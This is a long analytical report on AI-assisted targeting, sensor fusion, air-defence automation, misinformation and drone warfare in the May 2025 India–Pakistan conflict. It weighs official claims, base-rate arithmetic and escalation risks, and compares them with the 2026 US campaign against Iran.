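These differences can be very large, because most places along a border are empty. Suppose the software checks 10,000 places, of which 100 hold a gun or launcher, and is right about 94% of the occupied places and 94% of the empty ones. It lists 94 of the occupied places but also 594 of the 9,900 empty ones, so only about one in seven of the 688 places on its list holds a weapon. Software that called every place empty would be right 99% of the time, but it would find no weapons.

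How the model was tested matters as much as the fraction it got right. If engineers held back part of the peacetime archive and asked the model to predict it, they tested it on units that mostly stay in their garrisons, and someone using last year's map might also score well. A wartime test is harder to run because someone has to establish where the guns really were, and the strikes destroy or scatter them.

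Errors also differ in their consequences. A mistaken strike may waste a shell on an empty field or kill people in a village, and a missile strike on a nuclear storage site could change the whole crisis. An average accuracy figure counts these errors equally. The researcher Saima Afzal argues in Asia Times that even at 94% accuracy, a campaign of several hundred strikes would leave room for an error that triggers escalation. With a 6% error rate, 300 strikes would include 18 mistakes. The point about scale is sound, but the calculation is valid only if 94% was the share of targets correctly identified, and Sahni did not say that.

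Sahni was vaguer about soldiers on foot, who emit few signals. When asked whether AI had located enemy infantry, he cited "reasonably assured models", satellite tracking and live feeds, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Steered Planning and Targeting in Operation Sindoor, Army Says*.

The Indian Army probably used software to fuse and sort its data, since Sahni described the applications in some detail. The account of how well they worked is official and comes from the general whose directorate built several of them. Other writers make stronger claims with less evidence. An article in South Asian Voices says, without support, that AI targeting guided strikes on major cities. *Algorithmic Sovereignty in South Asia* (Sareen, 2025) says that AI fusion cut Indian air defence reaction times from minutes to seconds, but the works it cites for the two systems involved date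 from 2022 and 2024, before the conflict. It otherwise relies on public material and six anonymous interviews, and it repeats India's report of no significant damage to its air assets, which is hard to reconcile with the wreckage.

### Slow fusion and lost aircraft

Lalwani, Arya and Brostoff (2026) give a less flattering account in *Deep Learning From Operation Sindoor*. They think that unconnected networks, long transmission delays and "slow manual data fusion" may have slowed the Indian leadership's decisions. They quote an Indian colonel who wrote that "data delays persisted, hindering threat detection and unified targeting". India also failed to track Pakistani air force assets continuously. Arya is a retired Indian colonel and former defence ministry adviser, so the criticism comes partly from an insider, but some of the article relies on private conversations that readers cannot check.

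The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Sahni described an army system for locating guns and missile units near the border, many of which rarely move and have been observed for decades. Lalwani and colleagues focus largely on the links between the army, navy and air force, and on aircraft, which can reach another province within half an hour. India could easily have had a good picture of Pakistani artillery and a poor one of Pakistani aircraft. Sahni also said that engineers modified the electronic intelligence application "in record time" during the operation, which suggests that the army was still building its system while it fought.

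The lost tracks may matter more than the 94%, because a commander who loses sight of the other side's nuclear-capable aircraft may assume they are dispersing for an attack. Better fusion would remove that reason for alarm.

### The air battle of 7 May

Pakistan's best-known success in the conflict came from connecting its sensors to its fighters. Just after midnight on 7 May, as India attacked, Pakistan's air chief sent up Chinese-made J-10C jets with orders to target India's French-made Rafales. Shah and Patel (2025), in *How Pakistan shot down India's cutting-edge fighter using Chinese gear*, reconstructed the battle for Reuters from interviews with eight Pakistani and two Indian officials. About 110 aircraft fought for an hour, with each side staying well inside its own airspace. The J-10Cs shot down at least one Rafale, and France's air chief later said he had seen evidence of three Indian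 losses.

Pakistani officials said they had linked sensors on land, in the air and in space. A Pakistani-built system called Data Link 17 connected Chinese equipment with other hardware, including a Swedish-made radar aircraft. The aircraft flew well back from the border and sent its radar picture to the fighters. Experts told Shah and Patel that the fighters could then approach without turning on their own radars and revealing themselves.

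India also underestimated the range of the PL-15, the missile carried by the J-10C. Its pilots thought the missile reached only about 150 kilometres, the range usually given for the export version, but Pakistani officials said the one that hit the Rafale was fired from about 200 kilometres away. Better sensor fusion would not have corrected this error, because the sensors could show the pilots where the J-10Cs were but not how far their missiles could reach.

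In some accounts, the radar aircraft guided the missiles all the way to their targets. *How the AWACS-Guided BVR Narrative Was Built*, published by Quwa, a website on Pakistani defence, traces this claim to guesswork. A Chinese industry newspaper described the idea in abstract terms on 12 May. An American analyst then offered a cautious reconstruction, and in June an Indian journalist suggested that Pakistan had "likely" used a Chinese data link, the XS-3. Later writers repeated the claim without these caveats. The only published account by someone with direct access to Pakistan's air force quotes a pilot who said that his own radar locked on and guided the missile until its seeker took over. Pakistan claimed ranges of 160 to 190 kilometres, which were within reach of that radar. Ladwig notes that some sources attribute the Indian losses to ground-based missiles instead.

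None of these accounts describes any use of AI in the battle. A data link can pass positions from one aircraft to another without machine learning. Pakistan's air force set up a Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Computing (CENTAIC) in 2020 to work on recognising threats, fusing data and electronic warfare that adapts to the enemy's signals, but it is unknown whether any of the centre's software was in use that night. Sareen finds no conclusive evidence that Pakistan used AI widely in combat, but admits that there is little public information. Wreckage supports the accounts of Pakistan's kill chain, though not a role for AI in it. For India, an official briefing supports the use of AI, but outsiders cannot trace any strike to the software.

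Pakistan's advantage was also brief. A Swiss study reported by The Wire concludes that India had achieved air superiority by 10 May. That morning, Indian missiles hit a hangar at the Bholari air base that housed radar aircraft. These were a sensible target for India because Pakistan's fighters depended on such aircraft to follow the battle. But Pakistan would also need them to spot low-flying cruise missiles, including any it feared were nuclear. Greater dependence on a few radar aircraft in a fused network gives the enemy a stronger reason to destroy them early and would make their loss look more threatening.

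### Did China supply live intelligence?

In July 2025 Lieutenant General Rahul Singh, India's deputy army chief, accused Pakistan of receiving "live inputs" from China. As evidence, he cited Pakistan's statement, in talks between the Indian and Pakistani armies' heads of operations, that it knew an important Indian weapon was ready for action. Pakistan denied the charge, and China described its military work with Pakistan as normal cooperation.

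Some evidence supports Singh. CFR (2025), the American think tank, reports that India's defence ministry accused China of helping Pakistan reorganise its radars and satellite coverage before the fighting. According to Chinascope, a US congressional commission suggested that China may have provided real-time intelligence. In May 2026 Chinese state television interviewed engineers who had given technical support on site during the conflict. Choi and Zhang note in *China confirms it helped Pakistan’s air force during war with India* that this was China's first confirmation of such help. But it confirmed only help with keeping jets flying, not the supply of satellite data for targeting.

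Chauhan drew this distinction in his lecture of August 2026. He said that providing the engineers was a contractual obligation, like those Russian, French and Israeli suppliers have to India. American and Chinese companies both sell satellite images. He said India "actually would not know" whether targeting data had been sent over secure links, and called the question speculation. He confirmed that Pakistan had noticed when India moved BrahMos missile units, but could not say whether it learned this from satellites or from people on the ground. Pakistan did much worse at sea, placing an Indian carrier group 100 to 200 nautical miles from its real position. A live Chinese feed should have given a more accurate position, unless China chose not to share what it had.

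Both officers had reasons to say what they did, since Singh spoke two months after India had lost aircraft to Chinese weapons, and Chauhan spoke less than a month before Xi Jinping was due at a summit in India. South Asian Voices finds no sign that CENTAIC shares operational systems or real-time data links with China. Public evidence indicates that China gave Pakistan technical help during the fighting, but does not show that it sent live targeting data.

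An unproven feed of Chinese satellite data to Pakistan can still affect a crisis. If Indian commanders believe that the satellites are tracking their missile units minute by minute, they have a reason to fire before Pakistan can strike those units. They might also try to jam the satellites, which would bring China, a third nuclear power, into the dispute.

### What both sides have bought since

India is mainly buying sensors. Lalwani and colleagues report that it has fast-tracked a $3.2 billion programme for 52 military surveillance satellites, mainly to observe the same places more often. It is also fitting six more aircraft with early-warning radars under the Netra MkII project and investing in high-altitude, long-endurance drones. The three services have resolved to adopt common data standards. If incompatible networks were the real problem in 2025, these standards would help combine sensor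 data more than a better algorithm would.

The army is developing a single AI platform for operations, intelligence, logistics and training. In October 2025 Sahni promised a military language model within six months. A year later the armed forces signed an agreement with the Indian AI company Sarvam on research, training and decision support, according to Hindustan Times' *Armed forces sign MoU with Sarvam to boost AI capabilities* (2026).

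Pakistan's government confirmed in June 2025 that it planned to acquire 40 Chinese J-35 stealth fighters. It also said China had offered KJ-500 radar aircraft and the HQ-19 air defence missile. These plans and offers should not be counted as equipment in service. Afzal adds that the Gold Eagle 2026 exercise reflected the air force's growing interest in networked, data-driven operations. Pakistan has published no accuracy figure like Sahni's and no comparable list of applications, so any comparison of the two countries' AI partly reflects how much each publicises.

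Most of these purchases have two uses. A radar aircraft gives earlier warning of missiles and also finds targets to attack. More frequent satellite passes could reassure India that Pakistan's forces were staying in their bases, but could also supply the coordinates for attacking them.

### The pace of the 2026 war with Iran

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 shows how fast AI-assisted targeting can be. American forces used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that the system helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before it existed. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, described the effort as nearly "double the scale"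 of the opening attack on Iraq in 2003, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026).

The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that American forces hit over 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, by the White House's count. That averages about 340 a day, so the first day was exceptional, and planners had probably prepared much of that day's target list in advance.

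The software appears to have saved mostly staff work. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, an American army corps had earlier used Maven to do with 20 people work that took about 2,000 in 2003. *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*, in the Washington Examiner, quotes a Washington Post report that Maven, running with Anthropic's language model Claude, suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. DefenseScoop reported Cooper as saying that humans would always make the final decision, but that AI could turn work that took hours or days "into seconds".

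On the first day, an American Tomahawk missile hit a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed an estimated 120 children. The New York Times (2026) reported a military investigation's preliminary finding that the school building had once been part of the Iranian base next door and that officers had drawn up the coordinates from outdated data. An intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, describes a missed note and computer systems that did not communicate with one another. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) summarises a harsher account from CNN's sources, who said that the targeting platform carried repeated warnings to re-check old intelligence and that officials ignored them for "expediency".

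Both versions show that the world's best-funded targeting system failed at data fusion and human approval on a day when it had a thousand targets to process, but neither shows that AI selected the school. An Indian model trained on 26 years of records could have the same weakness if nobody removes outdated entries.

India and Pakistan could not match the American pace soon. A thousand BrahMos missiles, at nearly $5 million each, would cost nearly $5 billion, more than India's whole satellite programme. Ladwig found that four days of fighting had already drawn attention to the limits of India's stock of precision weapons. But even a tenth of the American rate would transform a crisis. It would mean striking a hundred sites, about eleven times the nine that India struck on the first night of the May 2025 conflict.

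The choice of targets also matters because some of Pakistan's command posts and radars might serve both its conventional and its nuclear forces. Command posts and air defences made up about a quarter of the targets the United States hit in Iran.

### Limited strikes or larger opening attacks

Ladwig argues that precision helps keep a war limited. He calls India's conduct "bounded punishment", a series of precise strikes with deliberate limits on their number, duration and targets. Good surveillance lets a government hit a militant compound and spare the barracks nearby, confirm that the strike worked, and then stop. The government may also misjudge the other side less often if, for example, it can see that troops on the move are going home.

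The events of May 2025 fit this argument, but they are weak evidence about AI. The nine sites India struck on 7 May were fixed, and its planners had two weeks to choose them, so they did not need machine learning to find them. The software helps more in finding guns, radars and missile units, which move and transmit. Attacks on these are harder to present as punishment of militants.

The opposing argument is that fast targeting and long target lists will make the opening attack larger. Afzal thinks the main danger is misplaced confidence, since leaders who trust what the system shows them will hesitate less before acting on it. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, warns that as such tools become normal, armed forces risk giving up human consideration for speed. Indian officials value speed. In October 2026 the defence minister, Rajnath Singh, ranked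 it above numbers of weapons platforms, according to Hindustan Times' *Future military power will depend on decision-making speed, not platform numbers* (2026).

South Asian Voices goes further, claiming that AI systems almost entirely bypass verification and political deliberation. The record does not support that. Fifteen days passed between the Pahalgam attack and the first Indian strikes, and nothing suggests that software sped up the cabinet's decision. Faster targeting saves hours within a campaign but does not oblige a government to start one.

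India's experience on the first night gives better grounds for worry. Its aircraft attacked without first suppressing Pakistan's air defences, apparently to signal restraint, and some were lost. From 8 May India attacked the radars. For a future conflict, Ladwig recommends preparing in advance to suppress the most dangerous radars and missile batteries. An up-to-date list of radar positions makes this practical in the first hour, which would help protect Indian pilots but also make the opening attack larger and more alarming. Pakistan would lose part of its radar coverage at the start of the crisis and could not be sure that India meant to stop at militant camps.

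After describing how a stray Indian munition may have hit the Kirana Hills, Chauhan said that both sides should keep nuclear sites out of conventional targeting. Software could help by blocking any coordinates too close to a listed site. But each side would need an accurate list of places that the other keeps secret, and would have to keep it current in every planning system. Information can still fail to reach the people who choose the coordinates, as happened with an American note about the school at Minab.

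## False alarms and false reports

Officers choosing a target can usually take hours, but an air-defence crew has to identify an object while it is flying towards them. A mistake can kill airmen on their own side or make a harmless object look like the start of a nuclear attack. Leaders also receive false reports from outside the military network, through television, social media and the other government.

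### From radar echo to weapon

A radar records an echo each time its beam passes over an object. When several echoes line up along a plausible path, software joins them into a track, a moving point with an estimated position, height, speed and heading. Birds and weather also produce echoes, so the software sometimes creates a track where there is no aircraft.

Operators must next identify the aircraft. Military aircraft carry "identification friend or foe" (IFF) equipment, which sends a coded reply to a coded radio signal from the ground. A correct reply is strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because the equipment may be broken or switched off. Operators therefore also check flight plans, where the track began, and whether its speed and height fit a jet, a drone or a missile. A classifier can weigh the same clues automatically.

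The network then ranks the threatening tracks by what they could hit and how soon, and proposes a weapon for each. Assigning weapons well keeps two batteries from firing at one drone while another gets past. The last step is permission to fire.

The Indian Air Force does this work through the Integrated Air Command and Control System (IACCS), a set of linked control rooms called nodes. In *Mission Sudarshan Chakra*, a collection of essays from a defence institute in New Delhi, Chinoy and Minhas (2026) write that a node combines tracks from military and civilian sensors into one picture, identifies them, evaluates the threat and passes targets to fighters, missile batteries or guns. Fighter controllers at the consoles handle identification and help an "air battle manager" evaluate threats and allocate weapons.

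Akashteer, the army's counterpart, is mounted on vehicles. It monitors the low-level airspace over a battle zone and links the army's radars to its guns and missiles. It also connects to IACCS, so a gun crew can see when an approaching track is an Indian jet. The network was far from complete in the May 2025 conflict. Pandey (2025), in *IACCS*, reports that the army had ordered more than 400 Akashteer control centres and received 107.

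### How autonomous is it?

Much of this automation is old. Chinoy and Minhas write that Indian systems were evaluating threats, allocating weapons and calculating interceptions as early as the 1980s. These tasks don't require machine learning. For example, a program can rank two incoming jets as threats by dividing each one's distance by its speed.

The newer systems are faster and better connected. According to The Tribune's *IAF-Army defence network gets major upgrade for faster response*, IACCS automatically sends tracking data to the most effective weapon, and reaction times are "measured in seconds". Sending the data is a separate step from firing the weapon. The air force and army tested an upgrade in 2026 on the front facing Pakistan.

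Official and press accounts often blur that difference. *Akashteer*, a release from the Indian government's Press Information Bureau, credits the system with "automated, real-time engagement decisions" but never mentions AI or explains who gives permission to fire. DefStrat, a defence magazine, writes that IACCS enabled "automated weapons release permissions" and credits "AI-augmented" systems with intercepting every intruder. The government's release also says Akashteer stopped "every inbound projectile" on the night of 9–10 May. That cannot be right, because according to Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), Indian officials the next morning acknowledged limited damage at four places. The Week's *Akashteer didn't roar or flash* (2025) repeats a claim that Akashteer can "instantly differentiate" friend from foe, and names the wrong manufacturer.

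The word "autonomous" also causes confusion. The Press Information Bureau's *Operation SINDOOR* (2025) says the Akash missile system can engage several targets in "Group Mode or Autonomous Mode" without defining either term. "Autonomous Mode" most likely means that a battery fights without a link to a higher control centre, with its crew still in charge.

The network uses some AI, or soon will. Pandey, a retired air force officer, says that IACCS uses it to help monitor enemy aircraft and make the best use of weapons, but gives no detail. *AI Air Defence System* (Kaur, 2026) reported in May that the air force was planning to turn IACCS into an "AI-native" platform, which suggests that AI had played a modest part until then. In November, the commentary *We should get a counter-UAS system soon* (Business Standard, 2026) complained that India had still not settled whether a soldier at a forward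 post could fire at a drone without approval from a headquarters "four hops up the chain", which suggests that software was not already giving that approval. Public evidence suggests that the network automates tracking, fusion, ranking and assignment, but not that it fires by itself.

### The planned Sudarshan Chakra shield

India intends to extend this network over the whole country through Mission Sudarshan Chakra, which Prime Minister Modi announced in August 2025. PMIndia, his office's website, quotes him as promising an "expanded nationwide security shield" over all public places by 2035. In late November 2026, Jagran's *S-400, कुशा और आकाश* gave the same target date and listed the main parts as Russian S-400 missiles, the Indian Akash and Kusha missiles, and India's ballistic missile defences. Kusha is still in development. Hindustan Times' *India to test-fire 3 Kusha interceptors as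 Mission Sudarshan Chakra acquires speed* (2026) put its range at 150 to 400 kilometres.

The government has not published a design for the new system. In an independent study by Chinoy and Minhas, contributors expect IACCS to connect to the system's nodes. IACCS already coordinates early warning for India's ballistic missile defences and controls offensive air missions. A shared picture gives operators more ways to check a doubtful track, but it also shows a wrong identification to all of them at once.

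The overlap creates a problem for Pakistan too. If its air force attacked a node to hinder Indian bombers, it would also damage India's ability to detect ballistic missiles. Indian leaders might mistake the attack for the start of a nuclear strike.

### Why most alarms about rare events are false

Suppose that one track in 10,000 is a nuclear missile. A classifier recognises 99% of such missiles and wrongly raises the alarm on 1% of everything else. (These numbers are only an illustration, since neither country publishes real ones.) Over 10,000 tracks, the classifier will almost certainly catch the one missile, but it will also raise about 100 false alarms. The chance that any given alarm is right is

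(0.0001 × 0.99) ÷ (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.01

or about 1%. A night with 600 tracks would produce about six false alarms, and the chance of getting through it without any would be roughly one in 400.

As with the Indian Army's 94% figure, the chance that an alarm is real depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common missiles are to begin with. The odds of a missile start at 1 to 9,999. An alarm multiplies them by 99, because the classifier is 99 times as likely to sound an alarm for a missile as for anything else. That raises the odds to only about 1 to 101.

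If a second sensor with the same error rates also reports a missile, the odds are multiplied by 99 again, provided that its errors are independent of the first sensor's. If the second sensor should be able to detect the missile but reports nothing, the odds return to what they were before the first sensor's report. The table shows how much the result changes under different assumptions.

| Situation | Chance that the alarm is right |
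|---|---|
| One sensor; one track in 10,000 is a nuclear missile | 1% |
| A second, independent sensor agrees | 50% |
| A third, independent sensor agrees | 99% |
| A second sensor agrees, but half of the first sensor's false alarms fool it too | 2% |
| One sensor, set to raise 100 times fewer false alarms, which now misses one missile in ten | 47% |
| One sensor; one track in 100 is a nuclear missile | 50% |

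Independent confirmation of an alarm is hard to get. If two radars feed the same classifier, a fault in the classifier will affect both. A satellite that detects a rocket's heat and a radar that detects its body are better checks on each other, because they usually fail for different reasons. In South Asia, though, a missile may land before a second sensor can report.

Prior knowledge of how an enemy is likely to attack matters as much as the sensors in judging a warning. In the best-known case, which Nazir and Imtiaz retell in *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles in September 1983 with its highest level of confidence. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly reported a malfunction. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected from clouds. Petrov later explained that he did not expect a real American attack to begin with only five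 missiles. An Indian officer could not dismiss a warning of a small attack for the same reason, because Pakistan's stated doctrine includes small nuclear strikes on a battlefield.

Nobody can measure the starting odds that a track is a missile in a conflict between India and Pakistan, since neither has ever fired a nuclear weapon at the other. A commander has to estimate them from intelligence, the news and what the other side has done that day. The estimate rises in a crisis, which makes an alarm far more convincing even if the system's false alarm rate stays the same. If the commander expects one track in 100 to be a missile, an alarm that would almost certainly have been false at the lower odds is about as likely to be real as false.

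The same classifier's alarms would be more reliable in ordinary air defence, where hostile tracks are more common. On a night when half of all tracks are hostile drones, 99% of its alarms would be correct. India's success against Pakistan's drone waves in May 2025 is therefore very weak evidence of how well the same network would recognise a nuclear attack.

### The helicopter at Srinagar

On 27 February 2019, the day after the Balakot air strike, Pakistani jets attacked across the Line of Control and Indian fighters went up to meet them. During the fighting, an Indian air-defence crew at Srinagar mistook a low-flying Indian Mi-17 transport helicopter for an enemy aircraft and shot it down with a missile, killing all six airmen on board and a civilian on the ground.

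According to Indian press reports, the air force's court of inquiry found that the helicopter's IFF equipment was switched off. It also found serious gaps in communication between the ground staff and the crew, and breaches of standard procedure. In October 2019, more than seven months after the accident, the air force chief admitted "a big mistake". In 2023 a court martial recommended dismissing the base's chief operations officer.

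The logic of the table also explains the crew's error. Pakistani jets were in the air, so an unidentified aircraft was much more likely to be hostile than on a normal morning, and the missing IFF reply seemed to confirm that it was. But a friendly helicopter with its IFF switched off, as this one was, also sends no reply, just like an enemy aircraft.

Automation might have saved the helicopter. The Press Information Bureau says that linking the three services' systems makes friendly fire much less likely, and the mechanism is plausible. The air force knew that the helicopter was flying, so software that compared every track with a list of Indian flights could have matched the helicopter's track and withheld permission to fire until somebody had checked. This would have worked only if the list was up to date and the battery was connected to it.

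Some automation may already have been available. Chinoy and Minhas report that the first phase of IACCS was to provide five nodes by 2015, four years before the accident, although it is unclear whether the Srinagar crew was using the system's air picture. A classifier that relied heavily on IFF would have made the same mistake as the crew, but sooner. Automation would probably have helped if it had been used to restrain firing, but it would have made things worse if it had been used to fire faster.

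Slowing the decision to fire is risky, because a crew facing a real cruise missile may have only 36 seconds to act. The inquiry's findings point to remedies that would cause less delay, such as keeping identification friend or foe (IFF) systems on and ensuring that the control tower and the missile crew talk to each other. India may not have solved the problem since, as *Four Days in May* does not rule out that friendly fire brought down some of the Indian aircraft lost on 7 May 2025.

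### False reports in May 2025

False reports can raise a commander's estimate of the danger before any sensor sounds an alarm. The Stimson paper describes the misinformation of May 2025 as unprecedented, and much of it did not require AI. Indian television channels falsely reported that Islamabad had fallen and that Karachi had been attacked. Other stories were about nuclear weapons or missile attacks.

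Nazir and Imtiaz describe the most alarming false report. They say that in the hours after India's strikes of 10 May, an AI-generated recording of a senior Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert spread on social media, along with fabricated satellite images of destroyed airfields. They do not say who made the recording, which commander it imitated or where they learned of it, and they name no official who heard it. Their claim that it could "easily" have led to a longer war is speculation.

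The recording would still have been a clever thing to fake. Pakistan's leaders would have known at once that they had ordered no alert, but Indian and American officials could not simply ask them. Contradictory reports that morning about a National Command Authority meeting would have made a forged alert easier to believe. India's best check would have been to look for physical preparations, such as warheads leaving storage.

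Fabricated pictures of airfields are easier for governments to deal with, because a Pakistani commander can telephone the base to check. Everyone else had to wait for genuine images. By 14 May the Washington Post had used these to confirm damage at six Pakistani airfields, but the crisis had already ended on 10 May.

The rumour about the Kirana Hills, near Sargodha, was that something had exploded there, that India had deliberately struck nuclear weapons stored under the hills, and that radiation had leaked. When the Stimson paper appeared in late May 2025, the evidence consisted of false posts about radiation and unclear videos of unknown origin, at least one of them from another conflict. The Indian Air Force had already denied hitting the site. In August 2026, General Chauhan said that a stray loitering munition may have come down there. His statement makes an explosion more plausible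 but does not support the claims of a deliberate strike or a leak. It also suggests that the air force denied hitting the site without knowing where all its munitions had landed.

This rumour reached senior officers, since an Indian air marshal answered it publicly, but he did so on 12 May, two days after the ceasefire. India's actual strike on the Nur Khan air base, just over a kilometre from the offices of the Strategic Plans Division, seems to have caused more nuclear worry than the rumour. Indian media, cited in the Stimson paper, reported intercepted messages suggesting that Pakistan feared attacks on its command systems would follow.

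At about 1:45 a.m. Pakistan time on 10 May, the Pakistani military's chief spokesman said that India had fired six missiles that landed on Indian soil, five of them on the city of Amritsar. The Stimson paper found no evidence that this happened. It suggests that Pakistan may have wanted a pretext for firing its own ballistic missiles, or may have misunderstood signs of an imminent Indian attack.

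The timing fits either a justification after the fact or a sincere mistake. Indian officials said that high-speed missile attacks on their bases began after 1:40 a.m. Indian time, which is 1:10 a.m. in Pakistan. If so, Pakistan may have started firing up to 35 minutes before its spokesman spoke, and he was justifying a decision already made. India's missiles struck Nur Khan at around 2:30 a.m. Pakistani time, 45 minutes after the announcement. A BrahMos missile takes only minutes to arrive, so Pakistan's radars could not have been tracking the missiles that hit the base when he spoke. They might have picked up something else, or Pakistani intelligence might have noticed Indian preparations. If Pakistan sincerely believed that missiles were already on their way, this would be a false alarm on the most dangerous night of the conflict, but nobody has produced the radar data or testimony needed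 to confirm it.

Debris caused similar confusion on the Indian side. Indian media reported Pakistani missile wreckage on several days before 10 May, but some of the pieces look like parts of India's own air-defence missiles. When an interceptor falls on a village, people can mistake its wreckage for evidence of an enemy attack.

An official denial had a clearer and more direct documented effect on public opinion than any of the forged material from the conflict. Pakistan's spokesmen denied sending drones into India on the night of 7–8 May, although the Stimson paper concludes that Pakistan appears to have done so. When India hit back the next morning, people in Pakistan saw the strikes as fresh aggression, and some members of the elite complained privately that their government should have struck the night before. Pakistan's leaders knew what their own forces had done, but they faced a public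 that did not know and wanted retaliation.

### Jamming, spoofing and intrusion

Jamming overwhelms a radar or radio with noise, spoofing feeds it false signals, and intrusion breaks into the computers behind it. Air forces routinely use jamming to protect their pilots. India's government says its air force "bypassed and jammed" Pakistan's Chinese-supplied air defences in May 2025 and finished the mission in 23 minutes.

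The crew of a jammed radar knows that something is wrong but cannot see what the jamming is hiding. An attacker would want to blind the same radars before either a conventional raid on an air base or a strike on nuclear forces. A technical fault or a power cut can also look much like jamming for the first few minutes. How the crew interprets the problem depends heavily on what it already expects.

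Spoofing can create a false aircraft track or hide a real aircraft. Operators who discover one false track may then start to doubt real ones. In *AI is Quietly Reshaping Nuclear Risk in South Asia*, an APLN commentary, the analyst Sahar Khan warns that leaders who think someone has manipulated their warning data may act quickly "rather than risk paralysis". They might instead wait, especially if they are confident that their own forces would survive an attack. Khan cites no case of either reaction in South Asia.

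An intrusion is also ambiguous because a spy who wants to read a network and a saboteur who wants to shut it down need much the same access. A victim who discovers an intrusion in peacetime may treat it as ordinary espionage, but during a crisis it could look like preparation to disable warning at the moment of attack. If the network serves air defence, bombing missions and missile warning, as IACCS does, the victim also cannot tell which of them the intruder was after.

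Interference also undermines the main safeguard against false alarms, which is agreement between independent sensors. Sensors that normally fail for different reasons may fail together when an opponent attacks all of them or the link that joins them. Their agreement is then much weaker evidence than the table's second and third rows suggest. A telephone call to an observer on the ground may be more useful than another radar on the same network.

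Khan proposes that both militaries adopt "pause-and-verify" rules for automated air defences, requiring crews to get a second confirmation before widening the list of targets during an ambiguous alert. Nazir and Imtiaz favour a similar principle for nuclear warning, under which strange data would slow the system down. A missile crew with only seconds to shoot at an incoming object could not always pause, but a government deciding whether to retaliate would lose little by waiting to learn what had landed. Its warning would arrive too late for a considered nuclear response before impact in any case.

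## Armed drones and loitering munitions as steps in a crisis

Drones are slow and carry small warheads, so a government under drone attack can usually wait to see what they hit. They are also cheap and have no crew to lose. They therefore look like the safest way for India and Pakistan to hit back at each other. In his Stimson Center paper on the May 2025 conflict, Christopher Clary finds that this was the first time both countries had used drones to damage each other. The drones of 8 and 9 May seem to have killed very few people, but the exchange grew over two nights and led to missile strikes on air bases.

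### What each kind of drone decides

The word "drone" covers weapons that leave very different decisions to software.

A person flies a remotely piloted drone over a radio link and decides when to attack. Software keeps the drone level and may bring it home if the link fails. The Songar, a small armed Turkish drone that India says Pakistan used in May 2025, is remotely piloted. Most first-person-view (FPV) drones are too, and their pilots use video from an onboard camera to steer them into their targets.

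A pre-programmed attack drone works like a slow cruise missile. The crew enters coordinates before launch, and the drone flies to them and dives onto the target. Pakistan's main example is the Yiha-III, developed jointly with Turkey. The defence publisher Janes describes it as "fire-and-forget", with a camera for targeting and guidance. The camera could send images to either a human operator or image-matching software, but only an operator could call off the dive after seeing civilians at the target.

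Radar-homing loitering munitions can select their own targets within limits set by their crews. The crew of an Israeli Harpy sets a search area and a list of radar types. The drone circles, compares the pulses it receives with the list and dives on a match without further human approval. If it finds no match, it eventually destroys itself. The Harop, a newer variant, adds a camera and a radio link, so an operator can select the target and break off an attack at the last moment. It can also home on a radar without an operator. None of this requires recent AI, since the Harpy dates from around 1990. Matching pulses can show a radar's type, but not whether it guards an ordinary airfield or a nuclear storage site.

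In a cooperating swarm, drones exchange data and divide up targets and routes. If the enemy shoots one down, another can take over its target. People set the task and the area, while software decides which drone attacks what, and when. The Indian Army displayed a swarm of 75 drones in January 2021, though a display is much easier than an attack against an enemy that is jamming the drones. Several hundred drones flying separate, pre-set routes are not cooperating, although press reports often call any large raid a swarm.

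### Two nights of drones

Clary thinks the fighting could have ended on 7 May. India had struck nine sites and Pakistan had shot down Indian jets, so both governments had something to show their publics. Pakistan's leaders apparently decided that shooting down jets was not enough to deter further attacks.

That night drones flew over fifteen places in western and northern India, by the Indian government's count. India's head of air operations later described "waves" of drones meant to "saturate" the air defences. By 9 May India was reporting several hundred attacks, which it said were partly meant to test its defences and gather intelligence. According to the Indian press, most of the drones were "poor quality, basic" models, which could clutter radar screens and draw fire while a few better ones watched or attacked.

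Videos, eyewitness accounts and debris show that India fired guns and missiles on both nights. However, Clary found no pictures of drone wreckage in India from either morning, and Pakistan denied attacking until the final night. The raids very probably happened, but the evidence for their size comes mainly from India.

On the morning of 8 May, India sent Harpy and Harop drones against Pakistani air-defence radars, probably with British-made Banshee target drones as decoys. India said it had "neutralized" a radar at Lahore and responded "in the same domain, with the same intensity as Pakistan". Pakistani sources reported attacks or interceptions at 11 sites. The Pakistani military acknowledged that one attack had injured four soldiers and partly damaged some equipment, which gives India's claim some support.

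The two governments described the sequence very differently.

| When | What probably happened | India's account | Pakistan's account at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night of 7–8 May | Pakistani drones flew over Indian cities and bases | An attack on fifteen places | No such attack |
| Morning of 8 May | Indian drones attacked radars | A proportionate reply | New aggression |
| Night of 8–9 May | Pakistan sent more drones, and India attacked four air-defence sites | A second raid and a second reply, which destroyed a radar | No Pakistani attack; 48 Indian drones shot down by midday |
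| Night of 9–10 May | Pakistan sent larger drones and missiles, and India struck air bases | A message after "relentless" drone attacks | A reply to Indian attacks |

India's claim to have responded with "the same intensity" as Pakistan made sense only to people who believed that Pakistan had attacked first that night. Pakistan's chief military spokesman said instead that India had "lost the plot". Even Pakistanis who accepted India's account could dispute the comparison, because Pakistan's drones had flown over relatively small cities and India had answered by attacking targets in Karachi and Lahore, Pakistan's two largest. "The same intensity" could refer to the number of drones, the damage they did or the number of people living below them.

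The denial also meant that Pakistan could not present its first drone raid as retaliation for India's strikes of 7 May, so publicly it had still not responded. On the evening of 9 May, after two nights of apparent Pakistani raids, the chief spokesman rejected calls for de-escalation. He said Pakistan had so far only been protecting itself and that India would "get an answer in our own timing".

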